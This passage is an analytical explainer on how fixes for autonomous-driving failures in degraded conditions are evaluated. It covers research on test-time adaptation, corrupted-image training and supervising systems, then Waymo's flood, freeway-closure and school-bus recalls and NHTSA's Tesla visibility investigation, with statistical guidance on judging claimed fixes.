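Averaged over six planners, recovery in fog was 57.6% for path error but only 23.3% for collisions. Under noise, the two figures were closer, at 36.4% and 30.0%. The table shows the fog results for five of the six planners.

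| Planner | Path error, clean | Fog | Adapted | Collision rate, clean | Fog | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 5.77 m | 3.78 m | 1.61% | 5.38% | 3.15% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.03 m | 1.00 m | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.63 m | 0.61 m | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.62 m | 0.58 m | 0.08% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.64 m | 0.63 m | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.35% |

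For CoIRL-AD, fog added about a centimetre to the path error and doubled the collision rate. Adaptation removed 91% of the added path error and 2.4% of the added collisions. Averaging the percentages across planners gives CoIRL-AD's centimetre as much weight as the 2 metres of error removed for ST-P3. Without ST-P3, the weakest planner, the average reduction in added collisions falls to about 16%.

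A remedy can do well on path error and badly on collisions. Path error is an average over every moment of every drive, most of them uneventful, whereas a collision depends on a few moments and often on a single object. A planner can therefore move closer to the human path almost everywhere and still hit a pedestrian.

P²-TTA also learns from a signal very close to path error. In a recording, the observed position is where a human driver took the car, so the position term pulls the planner towards human driving, and path error measures the distance from human driving. CoIRL-AD adapted with the position term alone because it has no suitable detection output for the uncertainty term. An experiment with UniAD under heavy noise tested the two terms separately. The position term alone cut the path error from 1.38 to 1.29 metres but raised the collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%. The uncertainty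 term alone barely changed the path error and cut the collision rate to 0.83%. Using both terms cut the path error to 1.25 metres and the collision rate to 0.72%.

When the car drives itself, no human supplies the observed position. The car ends up roughly where its own plan sent it, so a bad plan carried out accurately produces little correction. The study includes a small closed-loop test of five models on ten Bench2Drive routes each, again with heavy noise. The published rates add up to collisions on 18 of 50 runs with clean images, 33 with noise, and 28 with noise and adaptation. Adaptation removed a third of the extra collisions, which is better than that objection would suggest. But where the researchers had tried several settings for a model, they reported the one with the best driving score after adaptation, so they chose the remedy partly by its results on the test routes.

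The method also takes time to work. In the test that tracked recovery through a scene, adaptation brought no improvement in the first five frames, or about 2.5 seconds at nuScenes' usual two labelled frames a second. A car entering a fog bank at 20 metres per second would travel 50 metres in that time. The position term also depends on accurate positioning. When the researchers combined motion blur with typical errors of 2 metres in position and 5 degrees in heading, UniAD recovered only 3.9% of its lost path accuracy.

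One test used unedited images from a city that was new to the model, instead of an artificial change. SparseDrive, trained only on Boston recordings, had collision rates of 0.51%, 0.45% and 0.10% in three districts of Singapore, compared with 0.01% in Boston. Adaptation lowered the Singapore rates to 0.47%, 0.25% and 0.06%, although the software again had the human driver's positions to learn from.

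### From corrupted images to real mud

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested corrupted-image training in a real car. Their camera model had learnt to steer from 292,000 images of one 450-metre street. They made a corrupted copy of each image, choosing the corruption and its strength at random, and trained the model further on the originals and copies together. Then they drove both versions three times in each of five conditions:

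| Condition | Original model, runs completed | Fine-tuned model, runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fine-tuned model had no failures, while the original completed only one of its 12 runs in bad conditions. The researchers alternated the two versions, so a change in the weather is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

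The training data imitated some of these conditions, with software versions of raindrops and sun glare and a splatter pattern that may resemble mud. The real versions look different, but Lambertenghi and colleagues note that even simple imitations helped. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that a few training images of roughly the right kind can be enough.

The wet road is the closest thing to a held-out condition, because none of the corruptions was designed to imitate it, but it also provides the weakest evidence. Two of the six wet-road runs failed, both with the original model. If the versions were equally good, both failures would still occur with the original model one time in five by chance.

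The model had trained on the same 450 metres of street used in the test. It controlled only the steering, at a fixed 20 kilometres per hour, so the test did not measure braking for a pedestrian. Twelve runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22% (with 95% confidence). Still, this is the only one of these remedies that researchers tested in real bad weather with the model steering a real car, and the effect was large.

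### A supervising system

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the driving model's weights unchanged and improves the software around it. Every quarter of a second, a small vision-language model proposes tasks based on the scene, such as passing an obstacle or merging into traffic. For each accepted task, a conventional planning program can take over the speed, the steering or both. During a merge, for example, the driving model may keep steering while the program chooses the speed. A safety filter checks the final command, and for some tasks the driving model must pass a short trial before it regains full control.

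Between tests, the developers improve the planning programs using AI coding agents, which read the records of earlier drives, find what went wrong and rewrite the code. This makes it easy to fit the system to a benchmark without training any network, so the question of whether improvements carry over to held-out conditions applies to code as much as to weights.

With the driving model AutoMoT, the average driving score across Fail2Drive's standard and changed routes rose from 74.8 to 87.4. On the changed routes alone, the score rose from 69.9 to 85.8, and the gap between the two kinds of route shrank from 9.7 points to 3.2.

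Huang and colleagues revised the final system using 68 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes. An earlier version, frozen before that work, had a driving score of 81.3, so about half of the gain in driving score and 18 of the 25 points gained in success rate came before they tuned the system to the benchmark. On the 132 routes kept out of development, the final system raised the driving score from 79.5 to 91.8, nearly as large a gain as on the development routes. But the researchers held out routes rather than scenario classes, so a held-out route could contain the same kind of obstacle as a development route.

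Longest6, a set of 36 long simulated routes, is a better test of transfer because the developers never used it to revise the system. AutoMoT scored 25 alone and then 36, 44 and 52 with successive versions of the system. Another model, SimLingo, went from 22 to 47, though its supervising system also had lidar, which SimLingo lacks. The last revisions, made on Fail2Drive, raised both models' scores on Longest6, so their benefit wasn't limited to Fail2Drive's obstacles.

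These results are good evidence that the supervising system handles new traffic situations, but little evidence of how it handles fog or dirt, because the published scores don't separate out weather or sensor faults. AutoMoT and its supervising system also share a perception network, so dirt that hides a pedestrian from one could easily hide the same pedestrian from the other.

### Which conditions were held out

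| Remedy | New in the most demanding test | Already familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised training | Five artificial styles | Other styles from the same image generator |
| Frozen DINOv3 | The same five styles, for the planner | Probably real rain and snow, from web images |
| Adapting while driving | Singapore, for a model trained in Boston | The human driver's positions, supplied frame by frame |
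| Training on corrupted images | Real mud, drops, glare and a wet road | The street, and imitations of drops and glare |
| Supervising system | 36 simulated routes | The simulator and its ordinary traffic |

The frozen vision network has the best evidence of working on appearances held out from the planner's training, but that evidence comes only from open-loop tests on artificial images. Training on corrupted images has the best evidence of working in real weather, though on a street the model had been trained on. There is good evidence that supervising systems work on new routes, and modest evidence that adaptation works in a new city. None of these studies tested a remedy with the model driving the car in real fog on a new road.

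## Four fixes tried on public roads

Companies try out remedies in real weather and on new roads whenever they change the software in cars already in service. In the United States, some of the results become public. When a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A robotaxi company owns its fleet, so a recall rarely sends a car to a garage. The company usually updates the software or changes where its cars may go, often before it files the report.

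Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, which is fair because no regulator ordered them. However, the law requires a company to report a defect once it has decided that one exists. Recall counts are a poor way to rank companies, because a company that looks hard for defects will report more of them.

A fix can change what the system perceives, what it decides, where it may drive or what it tells the driver. Three Waymo cases and one Tesla case include all four kinds. Floodwater and poor visibility are degraded conditions in the strict sense. Closed freeway lanes and stopped school buses mostly are not, but what happened after Waymo tried to fix those failures is better documented.

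### Waymo and floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Nobody was hurt, according to a Waymo statement in FOX6's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

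Waymo described the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads, but didn't explain why the car kept going. Perception had at least partly worked, since the car had detected the water, but the car then responded wrongly. It may have been unable to determine the water's depth, because deep and shallow floodwater can look much the same from above. A planner that stopped for every large puddle would cause other problems, especially on a fast road with traffic behind.

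Cars also need more distance to stop on such roads. The formula that Vassilev and colleagues use gives a stopping distance at 40 miles per hour of about 40 metres on dry asphalt and 84 metres on a very slippery wet road. A car that recognises the flood from 60 metres away could stop in time only if it had already slowed for the rain.

Waymo's interim fix changed only where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop them from operating when and where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. The restriction covered all 3,791 driving systems in the recall that same day. With cars at risk of driving into deep water, a quick restriction was clearly better than waiting for new software, which would have taken much longer. After seven of its cars entered freeway construction zones on 18 May, Waymo needed about four weeks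 to start sending out an update.

The restriction reduces the number of floods the cars meet but doesn't change how they respond to one, so a car that reaches a flood could still slow down and drive in. In May, floodwater stranded a Waymo car in Atlanta.

Weather controls work only if Waymo learns about the danger early enough, and a sudden storm can flood a road before anyone issues a warning. In San Antonio, the best evidence of the flood was in the car's sensor data. As Waymo describes it, the interim fix does not use that data in any new way.

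Waymo told NHTSA on 6 May that it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required an amended report once there was a remedy to describe. A complete remedy would presumably have to change the car's decision as well, so that it stops short of the water or turns around. The car would also need somewhere safe to wait.

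### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones, in one incident on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

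The fixes and failures that followed overlap, so the dates matter:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April – 18 May | At least 13 entries into construction zones, in Phoenix and the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving for the second time |
| 16–29 June | New software reaches every driverless car, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
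| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents. The system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might steer through a gap in the cones to avoid a vehicle cutting in.

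The June fix was much broader than the one for floods. The new software improved the car's perception of construction zones. It also changed the car's decisions, giving construction zones more priority over other hazards and slowing the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and let staff do more to help remotely if a car entered one anyway.

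Most of the software changes depend on the car recognising the construction zone. After the update, the car slows down and responds better to emergency vehicles only if it detects that it may be in one. Giving construction zones a higher priority doesn't help if the car mistakes the closed lane for an ordinary one. One missed detection could therefore make nearly the whole software fix ineffective. Advance notice of planned closures doesn't depend on detection, but it can't cover a lane that a crew closes at short notice.

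The incidents in the November recall start on 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were none over the summer, the fix would have looked successful in September. The software may have handled ordinary closures well and later met unusual ones, or the cars may have driven fewer freeway miles or passed fewer closures during the summer. Outsiders could tell only if Waymo published its freeway mileage and, preferably, the number of closures its cars passed.

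There is no clear improvement in the raw counts, with 13 listed entries in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. But the cars may have driven far more freeway miles in the second period. The entries also come in clusters, such as the seven on 18 May. The cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a closure, those behind it may do the same. The 13 entries may therefore come from only a few situations that the system couldn't handle.

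#### Whether it was the same defect

A new recall in November covered a larger fleet. Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

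This is broader than the June wording, since a lane can be closed for a crash or a police operation as well as for construction. The new recall also includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, while the June one covered only the fifth. Some of the autumn failures may therefore have had causes the June fix was not meant to address.

Even so, the failures look very similar from the road. In May, cars drove between cones into closed lanes, and in November they entered lanes marked with cones. Waymo named poor recognition as a cause in June, and the November description suggests a recognition problem again. The same hazardous behaviour probably came back, at least partly for the same reason. Waymo's published accounts are too general to show whether the exact fault from the spring remained after the update.

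California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, treated the autumn incidents as a recurrence. On 5 November, three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV's spokesperson spoke of "recurring incursions" into construction zones and pointed to similar incidents on 18 May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that, according to the department, the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

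One of the incidents behind the ban was different. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected a possible construction zone. A moving line of police cars can hold back traffic where there is no construction, so that improvement may not have applied.

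#### The response in November

Waymo's 6 November update was meant to reduce how often its cars encountered closed lanes, but three cars entered such lanes three days later. After the California ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Rivers reports that it was still working on a remedy at the end of November. The fix in force therefore changed only where the cars may drive, as the flood restriction did. The freeway restriction is much simpler to enforce, because a map shows which roads are freeways but not which streets will flood.

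Waymo has a reasonable defence. In June, it had already restricted freeway driving when it filed the recall, and it told eWeek (*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*) that it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators". In November, it went further than California required by pausing freeway trips in other states. It has reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November recall. An operational design domain is meant to restrict a system to conditions it can handle, and Waymo deserves credit for restricting its cars rather than letting them learn while driving near construction crews.

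Waymo also cites its overall safety record, which Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Those figures are relevant to overall safety but are weak evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes. A crash record leaves out cases where a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, and the cars have probably driven too few miles in such zones for the record to include the crashes that could result.

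The DMV requires Waymo to show that it has corrected the problems before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways. According to Potter, the department wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has set no timetable. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is a sensible way to collect that evidence.

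The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision at an intersection. A car had followed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view before the collision. Waymo says that on 6 November it finished a software update that makes the cars respond better to manual commands. The update mainly changed how the cars make decisions, though the trouble began with an obstructed view. A driver who loses sight of an officer for a second normally assumes that the last instruction still holds.

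### Waymo and stopped school buses

The school bus failure came from a software release. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus but drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a media report about one such car (Michigan Public, 2025).

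Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would then move off.

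The change in prediction presumably improved the system overall, and may well have raised Waymo's internal scores. But it interacted with an older rule that had caused no known problems of this kind. The mistake did not require fog, darkness or dirt. The system had recognised the bus, and a car with perfect sensors could have made the same mistake.

Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then went past it. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. The correction changed what the system decides, so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. It passed Waymo's validation, and the company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already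 had the new software.

Austin's school district reported further violations after the software updates. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on nearly 3,000 vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal.

Any violation before 17 November 2025 could have involved a car that hadn't yet received the update. That includes the last of the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect, on 14 November. To rule that out, an outsider would need to know which software each car was running, and Waymo has that information.

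The periods before and after the fix also differ in length. The known violations before it happened within about eight weeks, while the period since then includes some 40 weeks of school. Suppose there were 12 violations in the first eight weeks, or 1.5 a week, and the fix then cut the rate by three-quarters. There would still be 15 in the next 40 weeks, more than half of the total. The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent even though most came after it.

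The later violations may also have a different cause. Waymo's correction addresses cars that stop for a bus and then move off because they seem to be in its way. It might have removed that mistake completely and still left cars that fail to recognise a stop arm or misjudge which side of a divided road has to stop. Waymo included other improvements to behaviour around school buses in the same release, so it may have suspected other causes too. Without knowing the cause of each later violation, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the fix failed or solved only part of the problem.

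Waymo noted in the recall report that the behaviour had caused no collisions and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Its safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which is a fair comparison because many of them do.

The point about sensors is weaker. Children often cross in front of the bus, where its body can hide them from a car coming from behind, and the car's roof sensors can't be relied on to see through the bus. The law makes drivers stop so that a child's safety doesn't depend on being seen in time. An absence of collisions is reassuring, but we would expect none from a small number of violations even if each were fairly dangerous.

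### Tesla and reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. When visibility is poor for the cameras, safety therefore depends on the software detecting the problem and warning the driver early enough to act.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who takes one second to react to an alert one second before impact has no time to brake, and at 65 miles per hour the car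 travels 29 metres in that second.

This account comes mainly from the regulator, NHTSA, because Tesla has not filed a recall report that gives a cause. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA is investigating whether that software fails to do so, and has not yet determined whether it is defective.

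Tesla has made several changes that could affect the problem. Some come from NHTSA's letter to the company of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*.

| Change | What it affects | What NHTSA has asked |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the detection of poor visibility, begun in June 2024 | Whether the system notices, and so what it tells the driver | How often it is right, and which crashed cars had it |
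| "Direct photon-counting", described by Tesla in April 2025 | What the system perceives in glare | How it works, which cars have it and how it did in tests |
| "FSD Degraded" alert changed from red to yellow, with its chime removed, in 2024 | What the system tells the driver | Why Tesla did this and how it affects drivers' reactions |
| Better handling of blocked cameras, December 2024 | What the system perceives | What effect it has on safety |

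#### The updated detection system

Tesla began work on the first of these changes on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash happened. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

That is a modest result, because an effect could mean just an earlier alert, which prevents a crash only if the driver responds in time. For the other six crashes, Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think the update would have made a difference. A fix also usually looks better on the failures that inspired it than on new ones, and Tesla was looking back at crashes it already knew about, at least one of which it had reported just before starting work on the update.

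Still, three out of nine would be a worthwhile improvement if it held up, and Tesla should get credit for reporting an unflattering figure. The larger problem is that nobody outside the company could check what happened after the update. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

#### Photon-counting

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said its "direct photon-counting" was a breakthrough that would eliminate the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture that software has processed for viewing. If so, it could plausibly help, because that processing can discard detail in very bright or very dark areas. But raw readings can't restore detail in a pixel that the sun has already pushed to its maximum, so "eliminate" may be an overstatement.

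The claim also concerns glare, but some of the crashes under investigation involved other causes of poor visibility, such as dust, which weakens the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and a crash-by-crash assessment of whether photon-counting would have improved detection, which would be far better evidence than the announcement.

The agency has also asked about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of cameras. Radar works well in fog and dust, but the title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

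#### A quieter alert

The new alert seems worse than the old one, because a yellow message without a sound is easier to miss than a red one with a chime, particularly for a driver who has grown used to relying on the car. The change could be justified if the old alert went off so often that drivers might have learnt to ignore it, since a milder one for minor problems could keep their trust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how drivers responded. It has also asked about updates that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real problems.

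Drivers' expectations also come from what the company says outside the car. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". The company also posted that it can drive in "whiteout conditions". NHTSA has asked whether such statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believed them would have little reason to take over in fog and might not take a yellow message very seriously.

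Tesla's main reply is that the driver is responsible. In a footnote on its website, the company says that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Supervision helps, because an attentive driver can often see fog or a low sun without any alert and slow down. But it doesn't answer the regulator's concern, because a driver who sees that the sun is low may not know that the software has lost track of the car ahead. The alert is meant to warn the driver of that.

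#### What the crash data can show

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. The agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period, so the count of nine may be too low. A fall in reported crashes after an update would also be hard to interpret, because crashes might have become rarer or Tesla might have missed more of them.

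On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The preliminary stage had covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In its July letter, NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to respond and asked for much of what an outsider would need to judge the fixes: monthly mileage with FSD engaged, the software in each crashed car, the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, and how far away the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear air. The agency also asked whether Tesla plans to file a recall for each change and, if not, why not.

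For every change, the agency also wants to know how much Tesla expected the crash rate to fall and how much it actually fell. Tesla may have the expected figure from its own tests, but the actual figure depends on the same crash records that Tesla says it couldn't search consistently.

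## How to judge a claimed fix

Even complete crash records wouldn't show whether a fix worked, because companies use "fix" to mean three different things. A patch handles the reported case, a repair removes the cause, and a restriction keeps the vehicle from operating in the degraded condition.

Suppose a driverless minibus fails to brake for a pedestrian with an umbrella in heavy rain. Its developer could respond in any of these ways:

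| Kind of fix | What the developer does | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Trains the detector on pictures of people with umbrellas at that crossing | The bus now brakes in the reported case, and nothing else has got worse |
| Repair | Finds out why the detector missed the person and removes the reason | The bus also brakes in other cases with the same cause, including ones that look different |
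| Restriction | Stops the service whenever the forecast predicts heavy rain | The forecast catches most of the dangerous rain, and the buses really do stop |

A patch is sometimes enough. If the bus failed because of one wrong map entry, correcting that entry removes the whole problem. But a patch causes trouble when a company describes it as a repair.

A restriction doesn't change the driving software, so its benefit depends on how well its trigger predicts the hazard. Suppose the buses would meet 200 hours of heavy rain in a year. Stopping the service whenever heavy rain is forecast cancels 300 hours, including 160 of those 200. Exposure falls by 80%, but 140 hours are cancelled needlessly. Forecasters are also most likely to miss sudden cloudbursts. If the 40 missed hours are all cloudbursts, and each carries three times the risk of an hour of predicted rain, the yearly risk falls from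 160 + (3 × 40) = 280 units to 120, or by only 57%.

Companies often combine a software change with a restriction, as Waymo did for construction zones in June 2026. A later fall in failures doesn't show that the software improved, because the restriction may have kept cars away from the hazard. To show improvement, the company would have to record how often its cars still met the hazard and what they did each time.

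### The cause and the pass mark

Before testing anything, the developer should state the suspected cause and what it predicts. If the minibus's detector misses people under umbrellas in the rain because it needs to see a head and shoulders, it should also miss people under parasols on a sunny day. If the cause is drops on the lens, it should also miss bareheaded people in the same rain. A few hours of tests could show which explanation is right, whereas a developer who only adds umbrella pictures to the training data may never find out.

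Testing each suspected cause separately can mislead when two causes act together. Umbrellas alone might raise the share of missed pedestrians from 1% to 3%, and drops alone might do the same, while the two together raise it to 40%. The developer would then wrongly rule out both, so the tests should include the combination that occurred on the road.

Before testing, the developer should also decide which score counts, in which conditions, over how many runs, and what result would mean that the fix had failed. Otherwise, a score that looks good by chance may be taken as evidence that the fix works. If a fix changes nothing and the developer checks 20 independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

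Yang and colleagues fixed their predictions for Singapore in advance and also estimated how many recorded frames each conclusion needs. Fourteen frames were enough to show that every policy's plan was more sensitive to darkness than to a pedestrian. For most policies, it would take between 57 and 1,326 frames to show that seeing a pedestrian in danger made any difference to safety. The most important conclusion therefore needs the most data, and a developer who picks a sample size for convenience may have too few frames to test it.

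A pass mark can still measure the wrong thing. The bus might detect 99% of pedestrians with umbrellas, as the developer promised, but detect them too late to stop.

### Replaying the failures

Next, the developer should run the old and new versions on the recorded failures. The old version has to fail again. If it doesn't, the replay is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fix works.

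Comparing the old and new versions takes many runs of both on each case, because small differences in timing can change the result. Suppose the old version fails in only three out of ten replays of a typical case. A new version that was no better would pass a single replay 70% of the time, so with one replay of each of nine past failures, it would seem to have fixed about six.

NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, an update to the detection of poor visibility might have affected three of nine crashes. That is 33%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 70%, so the result is compatible with an update that matters in few crashes or in most of them. The interval also assumes that the nine crashes are a random sample of all crashes in poor visibility, which is doubtful because Tesla's records may have missed some.

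Replaying a recording is also an open-loop test, so the footage doesn't change when a new version acts differently. If the new version brakes the bus a second earlier, the camera would be farther from the crossing, and a simulator would have to construct that view, including the drops on the lens.

### Variants, nearby conditions and other regions

A patch can pass every replay and still fail when the pedestrian carries a clear plastic umbrella. The developer therefore needs to test it on variants that weren't used to make the fix, preferably chosen by someone outside the team. *navdream* kept its test styles out of training for this reason, and Euro NCAP's robustness layers can serve as a list of things to vary.

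The tests should increase the severity step by step, because testing at one level can't show where the system starts to fail. Passing in the worst rain doesn't show that milder rain is safe, since the most dangerous level may lie in the middle. In light rain the bus's camera works well, and in a cloudburst its monitor detects the problem and stops the bus. In moderate rain, the camera may already be missing people while the monitor still detects nothing wrong. A fix that helped only in the lightest and heaviest rain would leave this failure in place.

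A developer can check whether a fix addressed the cause of a failure by testing it in other conditions that share that cause. If the cause was water on the lens, the developer should try spray from lorries, wet snow and condensation. Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with two kinds of noise showed that choosing conditions because they look alike to people works poorly. Choosing them by the stated cause is better, but if that cause is wrong, the developer will test the wrong conditions.

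A fix should also be tested in other regions, because a detector that has learnt about umbrellas may still miss a cyclist in a rain cape that covers the handlebars. The developer should run the old version there too, to tell whether the fix works less well in the second region or the region is just harder. Suppose the new version misses 8% of pedestrians there and 2% at home. If the old version missed 32% there and 8% at home, the fix cut the misses by three-quarters in both places, and the second region is just harder.

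### What the fix may have made worse

An easy way to avoid overlooking pedestrians is to brake for anything that might be one. Suppose a change prevents one collision per 1,000 heavy-rain trips but adds one needless hard stop per 100. That makes ten needless stops for each collision prevented. If more than one in ten of these stops led to an equally serious rear-end collision, the change would do more harm than good.

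Performance in clear weather needs the same check, because most trips happen then. Say the bus fails once in 1,000 heavy-rain trips and once in 100,000 other trips. If 2% of a million trips are in heavy rain, the bus fails 20 times in heavy rain and about 10 times otherwise. A fix that halved the heavy-rain failures but doubled the rest would leave the total at about 30. The doubling would also be hard to spot, since it adds only one failure per 100,000 other trips.

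Unexpected braking in Teslas shows how hard it is to interpret the numbers after a fix. Tesla released a software update in early 2022. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation covering 695,000 cars, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had 300 reports when it opened the investigation, followed by 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026).

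A fall that large probably reflects a real improvement. But the counts don't account for mileage, drivers may stop reporting a fault they have got used to, and later updates may have helped as much as the one in 2022. NHTSA also pointed out that the braking had not brought the cars behind close enough to cause a collision. The same braking might cause one on an icy motorway, where the driver behind needs far more room to stop.

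### Following the fleet

After release, the operator should measure failures per mile or trip driven in the condition that caused them. Dividing by total mileage can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in October, 200,000 of them in heavy rain, and has ten failures in the rain. The company updates the software, and the following June the fleet again drives a million miles, but only 40,000 in heavy rain, where it has two failures. Failures per total mile have fallen by 80%, but only because the fleet drove less in heavy rain, where the rate is still five per 100,000 miles.

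NHTSA's July 2026 request to Tesla for monthly mileage comes close to this, but that item doesn't include a breakdown by weather or visibility, so even a full answer wouldn't give a crash rate in fog.

Counting rainy miles with the vehicle's own rain or visibility monitor can understate exposure, because the monitor may be the part that failed. If it misses the worst half-hour of a storm, the miles driven in that time are left out of the count, and an analyst who looks only at the periods it flagged will also miss any crashes in that half-hour. Weather radar and roadside gauges are less precise about a particular street, but their readings don't depend on the vehicle's sensors.

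### How many trips it takes

The 3/n rule comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p per trip, and trips are independent, the chance of no failures in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Suppose the minibus fault occurred once in 1,000 heavy-rain trips. To show a tenfold improvement, the operator has to bring the upper limit on the fault rate down to one in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 heavy-rain trips without a fault. If 2% of trips are in heavy rain, the operator needs about 1.5 million trips in all.

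| What the operator wants to show | Heavy-rain trips without failure | All trips |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement on 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| A tenfold improvement | 30,000 | 1.5 million |
| A hundredfold improvement | 300,000 | 15 million |

A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would need just over four years for the middle row, and its developer would have replaced the software many times by then.

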